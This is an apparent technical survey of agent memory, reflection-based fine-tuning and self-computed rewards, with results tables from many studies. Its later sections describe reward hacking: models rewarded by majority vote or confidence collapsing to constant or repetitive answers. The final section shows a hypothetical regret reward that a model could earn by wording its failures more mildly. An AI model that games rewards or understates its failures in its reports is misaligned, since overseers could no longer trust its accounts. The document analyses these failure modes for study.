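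Agents can also hold on to a false belief even when they have the correct information. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "context poisoning" in an agent that played Pokémon. False statements about the game got into its goals and summaries and took a long time to remove, and the agent sometimes pursued impossible goals. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives a smaller example. A model's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number, and the model worked out the correct answer, 61, but then doubled it to 122.

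Deleting a false reflection may not be enough. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent's trajectories still contain the actions it took while following the reflection. A model that later draws lessons from those trajectories could arrive at the same false rule. They therefore built an agent that keeps its trajectories and their real outcomes, writes advice for each new task when needed, and discards the advice afterwards. They compared this with a version that stored the advice:

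| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the advice hurt performance in all four cases, and far more with Llama, but this does not show that errors spread from one lesson to the next through the trajectories. Wang and colleagues found that lessons linked to poor results often came from trajectories produced under other such lessons, though they say this association cannot establish the cause. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

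They also tested deliberately false advice. GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect versions of the same rules, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with each. It succeeded on 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules (about five more tasks) and 20% with the incorrect ones (about one fewer). A false memory is not necessarily very harmful. The harm also depends on whether the agent follows the memory and how many tasks it affects, and the rule about non-empty answers applied to every task.

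Errors can arise even when the agent learns from correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model updated its written lessons after seeing the correct solution to each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting. Lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, or merged puzzles that needed different methods.

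Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some drop from the best score is expected, because the researchers could identify the best point only afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory, although the paper says that every model fell to that level or below. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below their scores without memory.

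An agent can accumulate too many lessons even if it never rewrites them. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an ACE agent that could only add entries to its playbook reached 57% accuracy on a text-labelling task after 150 training steps, but fell to 7% after 1,000, when the playbook had 919 entries. It gave no readable answer on 72% of the final test items. False lessons may have contributed little to the decline, since a long list of competing instructions could also have made the task hard to follow.

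### Memory that helps with imperfect feedback

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a memory that doesn't require an answer key. After each task, a language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded. The agent then extracts a strategy from an apparent success or a warning from an apparent failure, and retrieves relevant entries for later tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%.

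The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by randomly reversing some of the true verdicts. Success rates barely changed when between 70% and 90% of the verdicts were correct, and were highest when all were correct. Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than a real judge's, because a judge may make the same mistake about a whole type of task and so produce many memory entries that agree with each other.

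Besides the verdict, the agent had its trajectory, which recorded its actions on each website, and advice such as checking the search filters could be useful whether or not the attempt had succeeded. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from apparent successes, and 49.7% when it also learned from apparent failures. Reflections on failure contributed 3.2 of the 10.7 points gained.

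ACE has also helped agents that had no correct answers to learn from. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports an average gain on AppWorld, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B, of 5.9 points with correct answers and 4.8 points without them. In both cases, the agent received the output of the code it ran.

*Memento-II* (Wang, 2025) proves that an agent with a fixed language model can approach the best possible behaviour as its memory grows, provided that what it stores is informative about how well its actions worked. In the proof, each memory entry consists of a situation, an action and the reward that the environment returned. The entries do not include explanations written by the model, so the proof does not cover agents that store their own diagnoses.

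ACE's results vary a great deal. Pham and colleagues tried it in 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, and the first playbook helped in five, made little difference in two and did harm in four. Three of the four harmful playbooks still did harm when cut down to the lessons that the model had labelled most helpful. Pham and colleagues therefore ignore the labels and compare success on practice tasks with and without each group of lessons.

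## Learning lessons from an agent's own record of its attempts

A lesson that helps an agent retry one task may be useless on the next. A Reflexion agent retrying a task may only need to remember which desk has the lamp. To help on new tasks, a lesson also has to make clear when it applies. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models can learn such lessons from their own trajectories. In one, the models wrote rules for themselves that did not reliably improve their play. In the other, a model became better at programming by training on its own explanations, even when they left out the final verdict.

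### Following a rule and discovering one

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, kept the weights of two models with 7 billion parameters fixed and changed only the rules in their prompts. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, played TextWorldExpress, a collection of text games such as gathering coins, doing arithmetic and obeying "Simon says" commands. After a few practice games, the model that had played them read its trajectories and wrote a rule of at most 80 words for each of eight kinds of game. The rules then stayed the same while the model played new games. Ray and Goyal divide this process into four stages, and a failure at any one of them can make the whole process useless:

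- Execution: can the model follow a good rule if it has one?
- Evidence: does the trajectory show which decision mattered?
- Update: can the model turn that evidence into a rule that holds in other games?
- Selection: can a trial on practice games separate helpful rules from harmful ones?

The shop example shows why good evidence does not guarantee a good rule. Restoring the code and trying both patches proves that returning `None` is better than returning 0 in that function. But the rule "return `None` for an empty list" would break a function whose results other code adds together. The rule "check what the calling code expects" works in both places, but comparing the two patches does not lead directly to that wording.

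To test whether the models could follow rules they were given, Ray and Goyal supplied eight rules written by people, each labeled with its kind of game. Success rose from 15.63% to 20.63%, or from 25 to 33 wins in 160 games, a gain with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 9.4 points. The human rules were only 15 to 38 words long, well within the length limit. The models could therefore follow useful short rules, but the rules they learned themselves were less useful.

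| Source of the rules | Test games | Change in wins compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160 | +8 |
| Model, from short summaries of its games | 160 | −9 |
| Model, from step-by-step records of the same games | 160 | −3 |
| Model, from pairs of complete attempts | 320 | −5 |
| Model, from two actions tried in the same state | 320 | −4 |
| Repeated search with GEPA | 160 | +2 |

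The rows come from separate comparisons, so they can't be used to rank all the methods. More detailed evidence did help somewhat. The summaries contained only the outcome and last 12 actions of each game, while the step-by-step records contained every action and reward, with some long observations shortened. The agent won six more games with rules written from the step-by-step records than with rules written from the summaries, but still three fewer than with the original prompt.

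Credit assignment calls for trying two actions from the same state and comparing them. Doing this won one more game in 320 than comparing complete attempts did. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps versions that do well on practice games. It played 642 games in its search, and its prompts won three more test games with Mistral and one fewer with Qwen. The interval for the combined gain includes zero.

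### Where the rules went wrong

Ray and Goyal then read the 32 rules that the models had written from summaries and step-by-step records. They judged only seven to be grounded strategies, meaning rules that named a situation the model could recognise and an action it could take there. Nine were plausible but too vague to affect the next move. The other 16 copied details of one game, got the goal wrong or were malformed. For example, one of Mistral's rules was to take a coin when the south door was open, whether or not it could see a coin.

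Using the fuller records corrected some mistakes. From a summary, Qwen invented a sequence of actions involving fruit for the "Simon says" game, but from the full record it correctly wrote that the player should respond to the command. But overall, the number of grounded rules rose only from three to four out of 16. These counts are rough because one person classified the rules and knew which kind of record each came from.

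Selection was also weak, because the experiment with two actions from the same state tested each rule on only eight practice games. A model that wins 15.63% of its games will win 1.25 of eight on average. Suppose a good rule raises its chance of winning each game to 20.63%, as the human rules did overall. If the games are independent, the model will win more of its eight games with the rule than without it 47% of the time. With a rule that has no effect, this still happens 36% of the time. Playing the same eight games with and without the rule makes the comparison less noisy, but eight games are still too few to recognise an improvement of this size.

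One of Mistral's rules for collecting coins passed the trial in practice games but then reduced its wins from five to one in 20 test games. That drop of four wins accounts for the same-state method's entire shortfall in the table. The other two rules that passed did not change the number of wins. An arithmetic rule that failed the trial would have raised Mistral's wins from one to two in 20, although one extra win is very little evidence that the rule was good.

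Setting a stricter requirement for new rules does not easily solve the problem. When Ray and Goyal tried this on saved results from a different set of agents, which had some routines already written into their code, success fell from 56.7% to 46.2% because the requirement excluded helpful rules too.

The experiment shows that a model able to follow a good rule may still be unable to discover one. It doesn't show whether a better rule writer would succeed, because the same 7-billion-parameter model played the games and wrote the rules. The same-state method also produced only seven valid rules to judge.

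### Training on explanations alone

Light and colleagues fine-tuned a model instead of storing rules. In their method, retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT), the model attempts a programming task, writes four explanations of the attempt, and is then trained to reproduce them. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, is smaller than the models Ray and Goyal used but several generations newer than the Qwen model among them. Each round of training used 64 attempts, including successes and failures.

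Let h be everything the model reads before it explains an attempt: the task, a shortened trajectory, the submitted patch and any test feedback. Let y be the explanation, which consists of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_(h,y) Σ_j log π_θ(y_j | h, y_<j).

Here π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to a token, given h and the earlier tokens of the explanation, y_<j. T is the number of explanation tokens in the batch. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Reducing the loss therefore makes the explanations more probable. The agent's actions are part of h, so the loss does not directly train the model to repeat or avoid them. Unlike RetroAgent, ROFT does not turn any part of the explanation into a score.

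Light and colleagues compared ROFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task and makes the actions in the better attempts more probable. They evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% of the problems before training, 48.0% after 40 rounds of GRPO and 49.2% after 20 rounds of ROFT. None of the models read explanations during the evaluation, so ROFT's gain must have come from the changed weights.

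The difference between the two methods is six problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. Light and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3.5-9B, and ROFT was again ahead, scoring 58.8% to GRPO's 55.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, ROFT's score is 26.8% in the paper's abstract but 29.0% in the results section, which matches the appendix's count of 212 solved problems. Both figures are higher than the original model's 23.9% and GRPO's 25.3%.

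GRPO cannot learn from a group of attempts that all fail, because none is better than the others, but ROFT can still train on explanations of those failures. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model, each on a single problem that the model had failed in all of its first 64 attempts. After 40 rounds, the success rates on two of these problems were 1.75% and 3.29%. However, the original model may already have been able to solve them, because a model that succeeds 1.75% of the time has about a 32% chance of failing 64 times in a row, and one that succeeds 3.29% of the time has about a 12% chance. A third problem provides better evidence of learning, because the model solved it in two of its first 64 attempts (about 3%) and in about 12% of attempts after training.

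### The experiment without a verdict

Light and colleagues tested a version of ROFT in which the model explained each attempt without seeing the final verdict or the output of the official tests. After 20 rounds of training, this version solved 246 of the 500 problems, the same number as the version with the verdict. Each figure comes from one training run, so a real difference of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Still, most of the benefit evidently did not depend on telling the model whether it had succeeded.

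This learning still had external grounding, because only the verdict was removed from the trajectory. The agent could open files, run commands and run its own tests, and the record kept what the environment returned.

How much an agent can learn from such a record depends on what it did during the attempt, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, the agent had to stop data from a failed software test from interfering with the next test. After making its change, it ran 70 tests and saw them all pass. It would have learned little more from the official verdict, which was also a pass.

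In the other example, two functions had an internal parameter called `session`, which clashed with a database field of the same name. The agent renamed the parameter in one function, ran no tests and declared the problem solved. An official test for the other function then failed. When shown this result, the model correctly explained that it had overlooked the second function. Without the result, the record would have contained the agent's claim that everything now worked and no test contradicting it.

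The model's explanation of that failure also became more certain as the model wrote it. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the second function "likely" had the same parameter and that it needed to check the original code. It could not check because the shortened record left out that function's definition, yet it stated the point as fact in its final paragraph. It was right this time, and the official test had pointed towards the answer, but training reinforced the unsupported certainty along with the correct diagnosis.

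Light and colleagues also needed the official tests to choose the 767 training problems. They had the original model try each candidate three times and kept those with both successes and failures, a mix that suits GRPO. They needed the tests again to see that the average training reward peaked at 0.563 around round 18 and fell to 0.483 by round 40. A developer without any tests would not know which problems to use or when to stop training.

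### What the explanations change

It is not obvious why training a model on its own words should change anything. Suppose that, after reading a certain record, the model blames the return value in 70% of its explanations and the wrong file in 30%. A large random sample of its explanations will contain the same proportions, so training on the sample teaches the model to do what it already does. In mathematical terms, the average change is zero:

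Σ_y π_θ(y | h) ∇ log π_θ(y | h) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | h) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where ∇ is the direction in which the weights would move.

ROFT departs from this ideal case. Light and colleagues sampled the explanations at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely than they would be at 1. If the choice between the two diagnoses depends on a single token, the 70% diagnosis will appear in about 72% of the samples. Training moves the model towards 72%, and further rounds can move it beyond that, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. The researchers observed that the explanations became less varied during training, and they think this may be why progress stopped after about 20 rounds.

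Part of ROFT's gain may therefore come from making the model more decisive, without much help from the lessons. A comparison method that trained the model on its own attempts, without explanations or selection for success, reached 47.0%, more than half the way from 44.2% to 49.2%. Explanations written by a separate teacher model led to only 46.0%. These differences are small enough that chance may have affected the order, but they provide no evidence that better explanations produced better programming.

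Some evidence suggests that the content of the reflections matters. In one variant, Light and colleagues asked the model to explain after each success how it could have worked more directly. After about ten rounds, its attempts used 13.1% fewer turns than with the usual prompt, although the training did not penalise length. Its success rate was also lower, at 58.4% compared with 61.6%, but this difference may be due to chance.

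They also examined which of the agent's recorded steps became more probable after ten rounds of training. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had labelled each step as correct or incorrect. With ROFT, 32% of correct steps and 21% of incorrect ones became more probable, compared with 44% and 45% with GRPO. Training on explanations seems to have distinguished good steps from bad ones to some extent, if Astra's labels are right, but nobody checked them independently.

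In another test, the researchers gave some parts of the explanations more weight in the loss. They trained the model for one round on 255 explanations of 64 attempts, then had it try the same 64 problems ten times each.

| Tokens given extra weight | Problems solved | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | – | – |
| Evidence for or against a decision | 54.2% | +3.6 | 2.3 |
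| Corrections specific to the task | 54.4% | +3.8 | 2.1 |
| Reusable lessons | 53.8% | +3.1 | 2.2 |
| Thinking before the final explanation | 51.6% | +0.9 | 2.2 |

Weighting evidence and corrections more heavily produced promising gains, but each gain was less than twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reusable lessons did almost as well, so the results do not show that evidence in particular matters. All the results come from problems used in training, and the standard errors do not account for how much results might vary on new problems.

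Light and colleagues warn that self-written explanations can reinforce mistaken ones or biased assumptions. ROFT does not check whether an explanation is correct before training on it, and they write that even a reliable verdict does not confirm the causes given in an explanation. They also advise against treating the explanations as faithful accounts of how the model reasoned.

### Why the results differ

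The most visible difference between the two experiments is that Ray and Goyal changed the prompt, while Light and colleagues changed the weights. But text in a prompt can work well if training also teaches the model to use it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents that could read notes from earlier attempts. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agents succeeded 56.4% of the time when the notes contained only reflections and 34.8% when they contained only trajectories. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempted a task, reflected and tried again during training. When it got its raw first attempt and a general request to improve instead of a reflection, it learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward.

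The number of lessons may matter more. In Ray and Goyal's comparison of summaries and fuller records, a model wrote one rule from three practice games and then read it in every later game of that kind. A wrong rule could affect all of them. Twenty rounds of ROFT used up to 5,120 explanations of 1,280 attempts, so one false explanation had little influence, but a wrong diagnosis that the model repeated throughout would not be diluted.

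Programming also gives an agent more to learn from than most text games do. Error messages often identify the faulty line, and the agent can run a new test whenever it is unsure. But rich observations are not enough by themselves, since Ray and Goyal's models still wrote mostly poor rules from step-by-step records. Those models were also much weaker at their tasks, winning only about one game in six, so most of their records showed losses. Light and colleagues, in contrast, chose training problems that their model could sometimes solve. A model that can sometimes solve a problem is probably better able to explain its failed attempts.

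The two experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Neither included a control for how much the benefit depends on what the environment returned. In such a control, the model would write its lessons from the same attempts with the observations removed or replaced with those from another attempt. Ray and Goyal's summaries left out the observations but kept the outcome, and Light and colleagues' version without a verdict kept the observations but left out the outcome. If ROFT still reached about 49% when the model was given neither the observations nor the outcome, its gains could not be due to learning from the consequences of the model's actions.

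Two other studies ran related controls. In *SRPO* (2026), a model writes a reflection on an attempt, tries again with the reflection in its prompt, and trains on the new attempt. With normal reflections, the trained model scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.7% on WebShop. Shuffling the words of the reflections reduced these scores to 66.2% and 55.4%, and using reflections on unrelated problems gave results close to those with no reflections. The content of the reflections clearly mattered. But a reflection on the wrong problem is useless however well it describes that problem, so the second control does not show whether a relevant reflection needs to be supported by observations.

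*REFLEX* (2026) varied the image shown to a critic, a model whose comments guided the next version of a program controlling a swinging mechanical arm. When the image correctly showed how the program had controlled the arm, the system needed an average of 5.5 model calls to reach its target. It needed 9.5 with a blank image, 10.3 with no critic, and 14.7 with an image from a different program. The wrong image therefore made the system slower than having no critic, although all the runs with a critic eventually reached the target because the system tested each new program.

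## Rewards a model computes from its own outputs

Light and colleagues trained a model to reproduce its explanations but did not score them. Reinforcement learning needs a score to use as the reward, and developers who have no answer key or tests can compute one from the model's own outputs. Such rewards often raise accuracy at first, but they can also strengthen mistakes the model already makes. In long training runs, the reward has kept rising while accuracy fell.

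### How a reward changes a model

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Light and colleagues used for comparison, gives each of the model's answers to a question a reward r. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

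With a verifiable reward, a program compares each answer with a reference answer or runs it against tests. Without one, the reward can come from the model itself:

- Majority vote: an answer gets 1 if it matches the most frequent answer in the group, and 0 otherwise.
- Confidence: the reward is higher when the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens it wrote, or had a clear favourite at each step.
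- Self-grading: the model reads its own answer, or the record of its whole attempt, and gives it a mark.

### Five votes for a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15, the correct answer, three times. A majority vote gives each wrong answer a reward of 1 and each correct one a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantage is (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77 for each wrong answer and (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29 for each correct one.

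| Answer | Times given | Advantage from the majority vote | Advantage from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The vote trains the model in exactly the wrong direction on this question. The reversal is exact only because the model gave two different answers. If two of the three minority answers had been 20 instead of 15, both rewards would have made 20 less probable, so the vote would have been partly right.

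A confidence reward would probably favour 12 as well, since the answers a model gives often tend to be the ones it assigns high probability. Self-grading could correct the mistake if the answer is easy to check, for example by putting it back into an equation. But a model that misread the question may misread it again when grading, because its grades are not independent of its answers.

### Why the favourite answer grows stronger

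He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when such updates continue. They consider training that also penalises the model for moving away from its current behaviour, with a strength β. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best the model can do under this reward is to raise it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

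This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer in the example would rise from 62.5% to 82%, then to 92% and 97%. Actual training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each step.

He and colleagues state a theorem that the model eventually always gives its initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the majority and every update makes it more probable. These two conditions do not guarantee that result, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 100%. Under these conditions, however, the vote never pushes the model back towards a correct minority answer.

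He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its preferred answer, right or wrong, and became more certain of it.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

He and colleagues also trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. At first, the majority-vote model matched or slightly outperformed the other on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tried different temperatures, batch sizes and other settings, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable combination they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes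 through the problems.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model rewarded by majority vote could answer "0" to every mathematics problem. All its answers would agree, so each would earn the full reward. Once the model always does this, all the advantages are zero, so further training on the vote can't correct the behavior.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems using majority votes as the reward. Its accuracy rose temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged towards a single output. In their experiments, only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. They also tested self-certainty, which rewards a model for confidence, measured by how far its predictions are from an even spread over all tokens.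 It led to collapse in every setting they tried.

Some confidence rewards also favor short answers. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, scores 0.35, while a fuller answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores only 0.08. He et al. found that training with this reward made the model's answers too short.

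Averaging over the tokens removes the penalty for length but lets the model raise its reward by repeating itself. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.80 each, and the model adds 50 tokens of repeated text with a probability of 0.99 each. The geometric mean of the probabilities then rises from 0.80 to 0.89, although the answer is no better. In He and colleagues' experiments, the two rewards that averaged in this way led to repetitive text. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

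Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by looking at the steps that lead to an answer. For their reward, CoVo, the model estimates the probability of each candidate answer after every step. The reward is higher for reasoning that points to its own final answer early and consistently. They found this pattern more often in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning. But a model that favoured the answer 0 from the first step would also be perfectly consistent, so CoVo also needs a bonus for varied reasoning.

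He et al. are more optimistic about self-grading when problems are much easier to check than to solve. They report preliminary evidence that a model trained on its own verification of such problems can keep improving without the usual collapse. The check then depends on a computation, such as whether some numbers add up to a target, rather than on the model's preference for its own answer. Such checks are of little help in verifying a reflection's claim about what a customer would have done.

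### When wrong votes do little harm

The early gains from majority voting also need an explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, training with majority voting raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.8%. Training with the correct answers raised it to 67.4%, only two problems fewer.

Majority-vote training can correct a model's majority answers as well as make the model give them more often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers, taken over 64 attempts, from 66.4% to 85.2%. Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right. Sharpening alone could raise a model's score by making it give its usually correct majority answers more often, but it could not change which answers are in the majority.

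Wilson and colleagues explain this by pointing out that each training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In the models they measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76. They estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 questions.

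Whether the errors matter depends on whether they point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues treat each question's contribution as a vector, an arrow in the space of possible weight changes. If n arrows have the same length s and an average alignment ρ, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, their sum has the length

s √(n (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

The sum of 76 unrelated errors would be only about 8.7 times as long as one error, compared with 76 times if the errors were identical. The useful parts of the update share a direction, so they grow faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

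The measurements fit this account. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, the contributions calculated from correct answers had an average alignment of 0.0066, while the errors introduced by the votes had an alignment of 0.0002, about what random rewards would produce. After correcting for the random choice of questions, Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote and verified updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for all five models they tested.

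Their explanation requires a batch large enough for the shared signal to outweigh the errors, which for Qwen3-4B-Base meant around 40 to 50 questions. It also requires the mistakes to be specific to individual questions. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the update did not change, but the agreement broke down when they reversed the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses. A widespread misconception could act like such a rule. For example, if an agent believes that every missing value should become 0, its wrong votes on many programming tasks will push the update in the same direction.

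The main comparison also leaves out 92 of the 256 questions in the batch, those for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from rewards based on an answer key, but a majority vote still rewards the most common mistake. The measured agreement therefore excludes some of the votes most likely to do harm.

A close match at each step does not make the training runs equivalent. Wilson and colleagues found that the model trained on correct answers ended with better majority answers on new problems. They expect votes to fail when training repeats the same questions often enough for errors to accumulate, which would fit the collapse that He and colleagues saw after several passes. But He and colleagues also found that training on a very small set of problems can avoid collapse, even if all the model's initial preferences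 are wrong. Errors may build up on those few problems without spreading to others.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests another reason why long runs fail. They replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. These labels were fixed before training, so a model that answered 0 to everything would rarely match them. Majority votes change with the model, so they would reward it for answering 0 every time.

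Whether majority voting helps also depends on the model's earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve with majority voting, but a version they had first trained on worked-out reasoning did. The improvement was larger when that earlier training included additional mathematical text. Majority voting seems safest when the model is already fairly good at the task, the batches are large and varied, and the model is regularly checked on problems with known answers.

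### How RetroAgent combines a score with a verdict

RetroAgent applies self-grading to a whole attempt, with a bonus when the model's own progress score φ exceeds Φ, its best earlier average success rate on the task. AI Agent Knowledge Base, in AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Retrospective Intrinsic Feedback*, describes this as learning "without requiring external reward signals". The paper itself contradicts that. Zhang and colleagues define the reward for an attempt as

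R = R_ext + max(φ − Φ, 0),

where R_ext comes from the environment and depends on whether the agent completed the task. The baseline Φ also comes from real successes.

In RetroAgent, only φ is the model's own estimate, because the environment's success or failure result also helps produce the reflection. In one version, the model learns whether its attempt succeeded before it writes the reflection, and compares the attempt with an earlier one that had the opposite result. In the other version, the model guesses the outcome and is trained on whether the guess was right.

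Using real success rates limits the damage that an inflated score can do. If the agent has already succeeded in 80% of a group of attempts, the bonus cannot exceed 0.2. This protection weakens as the success rate falls, and on a task the agent has never solved, Φ is zero and the model's estimate counts in full. Suppose eight attempts of equal length all fail. They get the same reward from the environment, so only φ distinguishes them. If the model gives four of them 0.10 and the other four 0.12, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with scores of 0.10 and 0.90.

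The formula for training the reflections may also fail to teach a model to recognise its failures. It multiplies the environment's reward by 1 if the model guessed the outcome correctly and by 0 if it didn't. If a failed attempt earns 0 from the environment, as is common, correctly predicting failure also earns 0, so a model that always predicted success would get the highest possible reward. A reward of 1 for every correct guess, whatever the outcome, would remove the problem.

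RetroAgent nevertheless performed well with Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares it with GRPO, which used only the reward from the environment.

| Task | GRPO | RetroAgent, told the outcome | RetroAgent, trained to guess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.3% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.9% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 11.2% | 32.6% | 38.3% |
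| MineSweeper | 39.3% | 47.9% | 48.2% |

These are large gains, but RetroAgent adds both the score and a memory of written lessons, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't show how much the score contributed. It also doesn't show how accurate the score was. It does show that self-written signals can be useful when the agent is also rewarded for real successes.

### A pain signal in a gridworld

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built an agent whose reward includes something they call pain. The agent is not a language model and writes nothing. It moves around a grid of seven by seven squares looking for food, and gets an objective reward of 1 for each step it spends on the food square. A formula called happiness combines this reward with how it compares with the agent's expectations and with a fixed aspiration. The agent then learns from

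well-being = happiness − w × P(pain),

where w is a fixed weight and P(pain) is the agent's estimated probability of being in a hidden state called pain. If happiness is negative, the agent records a "noxious" observation, and otherwise a "harmless" one. It updates P(pain) with Bayes' rule.

In the model of normal pain, a noxious observation has an 80% probability in the pain state and a 10% probability otherwise. The agent starts with a 22% probability of pain. One noxious observation raises this to 70%, and one harmless observation lowers it to 6%. A fixed calculation determines the probability from the observations, so the agent cannot argue it down, as a language model might in a written reflection.

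In the model of chronic pain, noxious observations have a probability of 60% in both states, so they don't indicate which state the agent is in. The estimated probability of pain stays at about 78% throughout. Yet this agent often did better than the normal agent. When the food moved to a new corner every 1,250 steps, the best chronic agent whose happiness combined reward and expectations collected an average of 4,215 rewards in 5,000 steps, compared with 3,814 for the best normal agent.

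In the simplest version of the experiment, happiness is the food reward multiplied by a positive number, so it can never be negative. Every observation is harmless, and even the normal agent's estimate of pain settles at about 5%. Neither normal nor chronic pain carries any information about events. But with moving food, the normal agent collected 3,102 rewards and the chronic agent 4,143, while an agent without pain collected 1,587.

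A constant deduction could help by encouraging exploration. If the agent initially values every action at zero, a small loss at each step makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. It then tries something new, which is useful when the food has moved. Petrowski and Gašić compare the chronic signal to such a deduction and describe the normal signal as an exploration bonus that changes with experience, but in the simplest version both signals are nearly constant.

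Better performance therefore does not show that a signal called pain tracks anything bad. The experiment also relied throughout on an outside measure, food. The happiness calculation included the food reward, and the researchers used the amount of food collected to choose the best of more than 300,000 reward formulas in each environment.

### A reward for expressing less regret

A developer might train a language model to avoid whatever it says it regrets. A program would score how much regret the model's reflection expresses, and the reward would be the negative of that score. The model could earn this reward by acting in ways that leave it with less to regret, as the developer hopes, or by describing its failures more mildly.

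In the shop example, the patch that returns 0 has a counterfactual regret of 3, one for each test it fails. Suppose the expressed regret equals the counterfactual regret multiplied by the severity of the wording, where a candid account has a severity of 1.

| Patch | Tests lost | Severity of wording | Expressed regret | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| A better but imperfect patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
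| Returns 0 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| Returns 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns `None` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

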